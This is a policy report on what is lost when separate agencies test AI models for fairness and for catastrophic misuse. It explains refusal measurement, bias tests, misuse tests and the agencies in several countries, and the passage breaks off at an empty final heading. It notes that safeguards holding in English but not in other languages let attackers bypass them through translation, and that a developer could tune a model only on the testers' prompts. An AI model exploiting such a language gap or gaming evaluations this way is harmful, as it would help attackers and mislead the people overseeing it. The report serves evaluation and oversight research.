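# What is lost when separate agencies evaluate AI for fairness and for catastrophic risk

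## What do fairness evaluation and catastrophic risk evaluation measure?

Fairness evaluation tests whether an AI system treats or describes groups of people differently without good reason. Catastrophic risk evaluation tests whether a system could contribute to very large harms, such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack, and whether its safeguards hold. Governments increasingly assign the two to different bodies, yet the same system goes through both, and both depend heavily on which requests it answers and which it refuses. The question is therefore what a country loses when two agencies each examine part of that behaviour, and what it gains. No study has compared AI models evaluated by separate agencies with models evaluated by a single one, so the evidence has to come from experiments on models and from other fields where regulators divided related tasks, such as medicines, cybersecurity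 and privacy.

### Models, safeguards and refusals

The AI models discussed here are programs that take in text and produce text or actions in reply. Developers train them on very large collections of text, then train them further towards the answers the developers prefer, rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a tester needs many replies before drawing a conclusion.

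A safeguard is anything a developer adds to keep the model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are trained into the model, so that it tends to decline harmful requests. Others sit outside it, such as a chatbot site's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and separate programs, called classifiers, that read the traffic and block what looks dangerous. These outer safeguards can matter a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that sets out the company's tests, describes two products built on the same model. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access.

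A refusal is a decision, by the model or by a filter around it, not to answer a request. Refusals can be hard to count. When classifiers on the earlier Claude Fable 5 flag a request, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, according to an Anthropic statement in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts how independent testers disagreed about whether this counts as a refusal. Artificial Analysis combined the substitute's answers into one score, while Vals AI also published scores that treated every refusal as a failure. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from flat refusals to "safe completions", in which the model gives whatever part of the help it judges safe.

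A false refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless or legitimate request. Many false refusals involve dual-use requests, where the answer would help with both legitimate work and an attack. For example, a network administrator and an attacker may both want to know which ports on a network are open.

### A fairness test, step by step

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual design of fairness evaluations to a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications under different names. Applications from an "Emily" or a "Greg" drew 50% more callbacks than those from a "Lakisha" or a "Jamal". The paper, from OpenAI, applies the same idea to ChatGPT, which can store a user's name.

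1. They take the first message of a real conversation. Later messages are no use, because the user might have written something else after a different first reply.
2. They have the model answer it several times and change only the stored name, say from Mary to John.
3. A second language model reads the replies in pairs. It judges whether one is better than the other, and whether the difference reinforces a harmful stereotype. Advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor would count.
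4. They subtract the reverse cases, where John hears about nursing and Mary about medicine. Chance produces some of each, and only the surplus is evidence of bias.
5. Human raters check the second model's judgements. The two agreed closely on gender and less well on race.

Over random English prompts, the surplus was less than 0.1% of pairs for gender, and the quality of answers did not differ significantly between names. In story writing, however, the surplus exceeded 2% for one older model, a result that an average over all tasks would have hidden.

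A test for differences between languages follows the same steps but translates the prompt instead of changing the name. The prompts match less closely, since no translation preserves every shade of a request. Even prompts in a single language often match less well than their makers intend. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a set of 9,450 prompts, about 91% of the groups meant to differ only by race also differed in other wording. A tester can convey a user's group through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that conclusions can change with the cue. A test that uses names does not settle how the model treats people who write differently or ask about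 different things, a limit that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge.

"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" tests for fairness to the person who is typing. Most earlier work concerned third-person fairness, which is fairness to people whom a system ranks or judges, such as job or loan applicants.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Testers use the word "bias" for at least three things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

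Unequal treatment means that a decision about a person, or the quality of service they receive, depends on their group. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measures it by signalling a person's group to the model, then subtracting how often the decision shifts against that person from how often it shifts in their favour.

Stereotyped description concerns what the model assumes or portrays. A standard test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, describes a scene and asks a question about it without giving enough information to answer it. In an example that Anthropic gives, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old meet the new members of a book club, and the model is asked which of them was forgetful. The correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the younger one could not remember names, which makes the 22-year-old the correct answer. Testers check whether the model's errors tend to match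 the stereotype or contradict it. Mythos 5.1 leaned very slightly away from stereotypes, in that it was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would have confirmed one.

These first two meanings are easy to confuse in practice. *TriEval* (2026), a small test with 30 pairs of prompts, treats different answers for different groups as a clear sign of bias. In one pair, a model described confidence, decisiveness and strategic thinking for one group and empathy, collaboration and communication for the other. The verdict was "no bias" because both descriptions were positive. Someone testing for stereotypes would probably have scored that pair as biased.

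Political slant is a separate matter from fairness between groups, although developers often call both "bias". OpenAI titled a report on political slant "Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs", as Fox News noted. Anthropic's test for slant resembles some fairness tests in using paired prompts. It has 1,350 pairs that take opposing positions, and it checks whether the model engages with both sides equally well and how often it declines. The prompts in a pair differ in the opinion they express, so a model could treat both sides equally and still serve speakers of one language worse than speakers of another.

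Researchers do not agree on what counts as a fair result, even within the first two meanings. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen et al., 2025) observes that they hold conflicting conceptions of fairness but broadly agree that it depends on context. This complicates evaluating a general-purpose model, which is used in almost every context.

### A misuse test, step by step

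Misuse evaluation is the part of catastrophic risk evaluation that concerns people deliberately using a system to cause harm. The rest concerns what a system might do on its own initiative. Misuse testers start with a list of requests that a model should refuse. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) started with 390 requests and kept the 296 that were clearly harmful. The excluded requests included 29 dual-use and 32 harmless ones, which a model might be wrong to refuse, so the resulting score does not measure false refusals.

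A second model then classifies each reply. A reply that gives usable help towards the harmful goal counts as harmful, no matter how many warnings it includes. A reply without usable help counts as a refusal if it plainly refuses or redirects to something safe. A few replies, such as endless repetition, count as neither, so the harmful and refusal rates need not add up to 100%.

Some testers also grade how useful the help is. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses a scale from 1, for nothing of use, to 5, for step-by-step detail that a bad actor could follow directly. The choice of threshold can change the ranking. A training method called NEST had the lowest rate of actionable content at the main threshold, but two other methods had lower rates at a stricter one.

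Developers run larger versions of these tests. Anthropic put harmful requests to Fable 5.1 in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Many of the areas, such as disordered eating, are far from catastrophic, but the scoring works the same way. The bare model avoided facilitating harm in 94.67% of its replies, compared with 99.53% on the company's chat site, which adds a system prompt. On a parallel set of sensitive but harmless requests, the bare model refused none and the site refused 0.34%. The system prompt therefore made replies a good deal safer while adding few false refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports safe handling of harmful requests alongside needless refusals of legitimate ones.

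Catastrophic risk evaluation also measures what a model could do if its safeguards failed, and a refusal can hide that ability from the tester. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a 60-question test of the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. Because models refuse some of the questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success. This adjustment raised the score of the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking from 65% to 83.8%, above the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold.

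All of these figures are proxies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a model's ability to supply information is different from that information's usefulness to an attacker. Uplift studies measure this usefulness more directly by comparing people who attempt a task with and without the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can show that a capability exists but cannot show that it is absent. In its example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in a benchmark, then 71% on a single attempt after other researchers built better tools around it.

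### Where the two tests meet

To show the overlap, let *g* be the user's group or language and *h* the type of request, harmless or harmful. The refusal rate *r(g,h)* is the fraction of type-*h* requests from group *g* that the model or its filters refuse. Ideally, *r* is close to 0 for harmless requests and close to 1 for harmful ones, for every *g*.

The misuse tester usually reports an average over groups for harmful requests:

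R(harmful) = Σ *w(g)* × *r(g*, harmful*)*

Here *w*(*g*) is the share of test prompts that come from group *g*. The fairness tester usually reports the difference between two groups *a* and *b* for harmless requests, *r*(*a*, harmless) − *r*(*b*, harmless). The fairness tester and the catastrophic risk tester might both leave out the same difference for harmful requests.

| | Average over groups | Difference between groups |
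|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | Developers often report it, as the false refusal rate | The fairness tester's usual result |
| Harmful requests | The misuse tester's usual result | Possibly nobody's |

This gap in testing matters for both fairness and catastrophic risk. If a model refuses to help attackers in English but helps them in another language, anyone with translation software can use that language to get the help. People who live among speakers of that language also get less protection from fraud, harassment or advice on self-harm.

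An average does little to rule this out. Anthropic tested seven languages, so it must have seven rates for harmful requests, but its results table pools them. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, a pooled rate of 94.67% could come from about 63% in one language and 100% in the other six. The real gap is probably much smaller, but readers cannot confirm that from the published figure. Fairness testers also report averages, with the same risk. The headline score in *Moral Safety in LLMs* is a mean over eight groups, so favour towards one group can cancel out disfavour towards another.

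The measure *r(g,h)* counts only refusals, so it misses stereotyped stories and answers that are worse but not refused. Some differences across *g* are also deliberate. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. Whether such a difference is unfair depends on the reason for it and on whether the company flags some groups more often than others.

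### Three possible losses

Separation could cost something in three ways.

A *blind spot* is a harm, or a difference between groups, that neither agency measures because it lies across the boundary between their tasks. The difference in refusals of harmful requests is the obvious candidate. But blaming separation for a gap in measurement requires showing that a joint evaluator would have measured what was missed. Anthropic runs both kinds of test and publishes them in one document, yet it still pools results across languages. Gaps also occur within a single task. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology recounts that advocates asked why New York City's law on hiring tools required no audit for disability discrimination and were told that it would be too hard to measure.

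A *double standard* arises when similarly serious harms, or similarly strong findings, are held to different requirements because different agencies handle them. For example, one agency might require proof before acting while the other acts on suspicion, or one might publish its tests while the other keeps them secret.

An *inconsistent refusal* is an unjustified difference in *r(g,h)* between groups. For example, the model answers one person but refuses another who asks for the same thing for the same purpose. Separate agencies could plausibly encourage this, because a misuse tester rewards refusals, a fairness tester penalises uneven ones, and a developer could satisfy both by adjusting the model only on the requests each tester uses. A *crossed test* varies the user's group or language together with the harmfulness of the request, so it would fill in all four cells of the table and expose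 inconsistent refusals.

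## Which public bodies run each kind of evaluation today?

As of December 2026, Britain and the United States test advanced models for catastrophic risk in government units that are not responsible for evaluating fairness. Regulators who oversee employers, lenders and landlords handle most discrimination, and they seldom test general-purpose models themselves. The European Union covers both harms in one law but assigns them to different offices. Singapore's and Japan's institutes work on both but have no power to compel anyone.

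In the UK government and the US federal government, the bodies that test models for catastrophic risk have little legal power over developers. The agencies that enforce discrimination law have few means of testing a model.

### The United Kingdom

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a remit that covered both fairness and catastrophic risk. Its founding paper listed dual-use capabilities (such as help with biological or cyber attacks), the security of AI systems, loss of human control, and societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

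In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Its remit still included a broad range of risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, and harm that models might cause without anyone misusing them. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed.

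In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described these as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the remit in the founding paper, but it may be a fair description of the team's work if bias had only ever taken up a small share of staff time. Kyle gave no figures in either document, so outsiders cannot tell how much fairness testing stopped.

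Kyle pointed to two places where the department would deal with bias instead. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports projects that develop remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. Neither is a laboratory that examines the most capable new models (frontier models) before release.

Two other bodies, neither of which Kyle mentioned, handle enforcement. The Equality and Human Rights Commission applies the Equality Act, and the data protection regulator applies the rules on fair use of personal data. Either could act against an employer whose screening tool disadvantages women, for example.

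### Washington's classified cyber tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It assigns the testing of cyber capabilities largely to security agencies.

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), consulting other offices, develop classified benchmarks of what AI models can do in cyberspace. They also set a threshold.
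2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development crosses that threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

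Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly authorises no licensing requirement. Whether participation is voluntary in practice is debatable. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, calls the scheme a de facto licensing system in its full title. The government has also used compulsory powers outside the order. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites*.

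The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but useful to someone making a biological weapon would not qualify. The order also does not mention discrimination.

The choice of trusted partners still raises a fairness question, because it decides who gets the strongest defensive tools first. Another section of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that agencies should help to obtain such tools. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Without criteria, a small hospital that is passed over cannot show that the choice was unreasonable.

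The Federation also objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, carry out the assessments, and that the government's standards institute publish the criteria for partners.

Outsiders know little about how the scheme has turned out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the agencies had until 1 August 2026 to build the benchmarks and the voluntary framework. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner listed open questions including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers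 from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because AISI's work depends on access to American models.

In the autumn, the White House also launched a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Under the plan, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Companies would then set some of the standards for their own models.

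### CAISSI

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for unclassified testing. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

The Commerce Department created the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*, 2026). It took its current name in autumn 2026.

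The mission statement of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but does not list bias between groups. The centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, and also assesses foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour and foreign influence.

The centre is small, and its leadership has changed repeatedly. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). SAN reported that the administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days because of ties to Anthropic. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's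 head has since also served as the centre's acting director.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could soften the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it money and influence.

Reports that the centre has stopped publishing need some qualification. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order, according to unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal cited by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let the research appear where possible. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative, complained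 that the centre no longer published its results on how Chinese models manipulate content.

NIST (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI then jointly examined another Chinese model for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), and NIST lists a later item on a third, GLM-5.3. In late November, CAISI released a draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), for public comment.

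The list includes no new assessment of an American model since June. The most likely explanation is that the pause mainly affected American models, which are the ones most Americans use. This is an inference from the list, as no official has explained the pattern.

### Political slant, handled through purchasing

The federal government deals with political slant in AI through a third channel, its own contracts. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government. The budget office told agencies how to apply it in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

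Any agency that buys a language model must write two principles into the contract. The model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. It must also be politically neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users prompt for those judgements or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract.

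The memo doesn't set up a testing body. At a minimum, the agency asks the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, user guides and a way for users to report bad outputs. It can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired political prompts, and for the types of output that the safety filters block. In some cases it will need scores across several languages. The filter information and language scores together would provide part of a crossed test. But the additional requests are optional and meant to check for slant, so no one has to combine the two.

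National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where feasible. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The Department of Energy has read its duties more broadly. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), from the department's procurement officials, defines bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness in outcomes, which covers groups of people as well as political sides. Before buying an AI system, an office must complete an assessment that covers civil rights, privacy, cybersecurity and the need for bias testing. Before the system goes into operation, it must be tested for accuracy, bias and security weaknesses.

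This is the closest thing to joint evaluation in the federal government's recent rules, though "security" here means that the system resists attack, not that it refuses to help an attacker. The rules also exclude national security systems and, for now, management and operating contracts. Contractors run most of the department's national laboratories under such contracts, so the exemption covers many of the places where its weapons experts work.

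NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI supports AI evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a General Services Administration platform. This is one place where the government's catastrophic risk testers could see the same products as its buyers.

### Who still pursues AI discrimination in Washington?

The main federal statutes against discrimination in employment, credit and housing still apply, whether a person or a model makes the decision. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the employment law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shares responsibility for lending, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development handles housing complaints.

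Federal enforcement against discrimination has narrowed a great deal. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending charges of this type. This matters more for AI than for most technologies, because when a hiring model disadvantages a group, the cause is usually a pattern it learned rather than an explicit instruction. Agencies can still pursue intentional discrimination, and individuals can still sue, as job applicants have done over screening software made by Workday.

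None of these agencies has a standing programme for testing general-purpose models. But NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has the relevant skill. It has long tested face recognition software and reported how error rates differ between demographic groups.

The Justice Department has opposed Colorado's attempt to fill the gap. It intervened in a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI against the state's algorithmic discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Civil rights advocates warn that new federal policies could hinder states from regulating discriminatory AI (Brown, 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*).

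### The states

California separates the two harms by technology. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, associates discrimination with "relatively simple tools" that predict things like who will repay a loan, and catastrophe with frontier models. In one of its examples of discrimination, a health algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it learned from past spending, and the health system had spent less on Black patients.

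This division causes trouble because an employer can now ask a frontier model to rank job applications. The simple tool and the frontier model are then the same system, and two sets of rules apply to it.

California regulates catastrophic risk through SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts the most requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

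On the fairness side, California's Civil Rights Department enforces rules on automated decisions in employment that took effect in October 2025. Under these rules, an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, can count for or against the employer in a discrimination case. The California Privacy Protection Agency has separate rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions. From January 2027, these businesses must give people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out.

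New York follows a similar pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive developers' disclosures, and the attorney general can sue. Other bodies handle discrimination, including New York City's consumer protection department, which enforces the city's audit law for hiring tools.

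In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination, which only the attorney general can enforce. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026, then moved to replace it with a narrower law about notices and explanations that would start in January 2027. Colorado has no comparable statute on catastrophic risk.

State officials mostly read what companies send them and do not test models themselves. But California's attorney general can sue over both concealed safety incidents and discrimination, so that office could in principle notice when both complaints concern the same model. Congress may remove some of these state powers. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury.

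### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and high-risk uses separately. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities supervise high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking.

Discrimination is a central concern for high-risk uses. According to the California committee's summary, before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, use data good enough to minimise discriminatory outcomes, and arrange human oversight. Some providers need an outside body to check their work. Some users, mainly public bodies and certain lenders and insurers, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

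Each country also names bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone's rights have been infringed, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. British and American equality regulators have no equally direct power.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the law addresses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. On its face, this includes discrimination. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Its first draft, of November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks. The final version, of July 2025, requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;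 loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists non-discrimination among the matters to consider when looking for other systemic risks. A developer can therefore comply without running a detailed fairness test, provided that it has considered discrimination and found no systemic risk.

The Act does link the two halves. For example, if a national authority cannot finish investigating a hiring tool because it lacks information about the general-purpose model the tool is built on, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Under this arrangement, information passes mainly from the AI Office to national authorities, and only once an investigation has begun.

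The two halves also take effect at different times. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start on that second date too, but EU lawmakers moved in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. On that timetable, the Commission can fine a developer over its handling of cyber risk 16 months before a national authority can fine anyone for selling a hiring system trained on poor data. Existing equality and data protection law applies in the meantime.

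### Singapore and Japan

Singapore's AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, works alongside the government's media and technology regulator. In late 2024 the regulator had people from nine Asian countries probe four models for cultural bias, in English and in local languages. In 2025 Singapore led other countries' institutes in testing whether models' safeguards held in ten languages.

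That second project measured the difference between groups on harmful requests, which the previous section found was at risk of being no one's responsibility. It shows that a public body can run such a test when its remit allows. But its topics were closer to everyday crime and privacy than to weapons of mass destruction, so it does not show that anyone has run a similar test for catastrophic misuse.

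Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, covers both subjects in its guide to evaluation, which lists fairness and inclusion alongside high-risk use and security. Developers are not required to follow the guide.

### The bodies side by side

The table shows where each harm sits. "Voluntary" means that developers decide whether to take part.

| Body | Harm | Legal power | Publication |
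|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse; serious crime; loss of control | None over developers; voluntary access | Research and some test results |
| UK equality and data protection regulators | Discrimination; unfair use of personal data | Investigation and enforcement under existing law | Guidance and some enforcement decisions |
| US NSA, with other agencies | Cyber capabilities | Designates covered models; voluntary access | Benchmarks classified; framework unpublished as of October 2026 |
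| CAISSI | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign influence | None over developers; voluntary agreements | Methods and assessments of Chinese models since June 2026 |
| US agencies buying AI | Political slant | Contract terms, including termination | No duty to publish vendors' answers |
| US employment, credit and housing regulators | Discrimination | Enforcement under civil rights and lending law, now narrower | Court filings and settlements |
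| California Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Catastrophic risk | Incident reports; penalties up to $1 million | Developers publish frameworks; the state summarises incidents |
| California Civil Rights Department and Privacy Protection Agency | Discrimination; automated decisions | Investigation and penalties | Rules and enforcement actions |
| New York Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Catastrophic risk | Disclosures and penalties from January 2027 | Developers will publish frameworks |
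| Colorado attorney general | Automated decisions, including discrimination | Sole enforcer of the state's AI law | Court filings |
| EU AI Office | Systemic risk from general-purpose models | Can demand information, evaluate models and propose fines | Developers' full safety reports go to the Office |
| EU national authorities and fundamental rights bodies | Safety and discrimination in high-risk uses | Documents, tests and fines, once the duties apply | Public register of many high-risk systems |
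| Singapore's institute | Bias and failures of safeguards | None | Results of joint tests |
| Japan's institute | Fairness, security and high-risk use | None | Guidance |

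## Why were the two separated, and what do defenders of separation say?

The ministers who narrowed the remits of the British and American institutes in 2025 each gave their reasons in a few sentences. Commentators have made the case more fully, arguing that an agency looking for catastrophic risks needs a narrow mission, specialist staff and access to secrets. They also expect such an agency to lose political support if it has to rule on what counts as bias.

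### Keeping bioweapons tests out of the culture war

In March 2024, a committee that advises the White House held a panel on what the term "AI safety" should cover. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that one attendee worried a broad definition would group the nonpolitical work of preventing bioweapons with content moderation, which is inherently political. Conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI". The worry was topical because Google's Gemini had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black.

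Albergotti compares the broad meaning to an imaginary expansion of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm. If the agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions, it would lack the capacity to do it all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti that extinction and unfair bank loans are different risks and need different names.

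In a factory, a safety inspector examines the machines and a discrimination investigator examines the personnel files. The comparison to AI is imperfect because misuse testers and fairness testers often both examine how a model responds to requests.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed the history. She told Albergotti that academics and corporate trust and safety teams had always used "safety" broadly, and that the British institute was the one trying to narrow its meaning.

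Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, makes the most developed case for a focused federal evaluator. Ball wrote it in early 2025, after a White House memo had suggested that agencies consider firing recently hired staff, who included almost everyone at the institute. He wanted the government to keep the institute and increase its funding, because someone in government must know whether AI models could help malicious people cause catastrophes. He blamed the Biden administration for polarising the subject and for defining safety too broadly for anyone to carry out an effective policy.

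Ball reported that many people in Washington believed the institute was making AI "woke", but he knew of nothing it had published that fitted the description. If he is right, the institute was blamed for bias work that it hardly did, because it shared a label with people who did more of it. A narrow mission would not have prevented that, though a different name might have.

Ball's ideal agency would leave out bias and misinformation, but it would cover a good deal besides catastrophe. He wanted it eventually to help others build tests for ordinary uses of AI, such as updating a hospital's records.

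The United States has since tried something close to Ball's plan. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship but gave no example. He promised that the institute's standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never had the power to enforce standards. The renamed centre kept its tests for catastrophic risk.

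Political trouble followed anyway, but neither the removal of Burns nor the pause in public reports was about bias. Narrowing the mission may have removed one source of political conflict, but it left others. A broader institute might have been abolished. To test properly whether a narrow mission protects an institute, researchers would need to follow narrow and broad institutes in several countries through changes of government.

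### Scientists, specialists and secrets

In Britain, Kyle was more concerned with who should make the judgements. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's staff are scientists and "are not politicians – nor should they be". They therefore do not decide what counts as bias or discrimination.

A serious argument for separation is that whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is largely a factual question, while whether its career advice is biased depends on the definition of fairness. In a democracy, the choice of that definition arguably belongs to legislators and courts.

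But scientists can measure a difference between groups without deciding whether it is wrong, and Kyle's own institute had already done so. The AI Safety Institute (2024) invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers for them. When a teenager who liked French and history was described as having affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. Misuse testers also make value judgements, for example when they decide which dual-use requests a model should refuse.

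The argument that the two kinds of testing need different specialists is stronger. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report from Kyle's department, lists several difficulties in fairness testing. Testers need demographic data that organisations struggle to collect, they must choose between competing measures of fairness, and a purely technical fix can breach equality law. Fairness testing therefore needs lawyers and people who know the hospital or workplace in question, while a bioweapons test needs biologists, some with security clearance.

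These differences justify separate teams, but not necessarily separate agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that pools experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. If the government can combine specialists from so many agencies to study national security risks, it could presumably add some who study discrimination.

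Secrecy is the other practical reason for the separation. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), only governments can run tests related to national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. The institute also kept its methods confidential so that no one could use them to manipulate the results. Kyle told the Munich conference that Britain would share its results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

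Fairness tests usually involve less that needs to be kept secret than catastrophic-risk tests do, and the people a system treats badly may need the results. But DSIT's 2023 paper also put bias in the institute's remit, so DSIT evidently thought one institute could keep some work secret and publish the rest. The institute did this when it published its career advice results.

### The reaction in Britain

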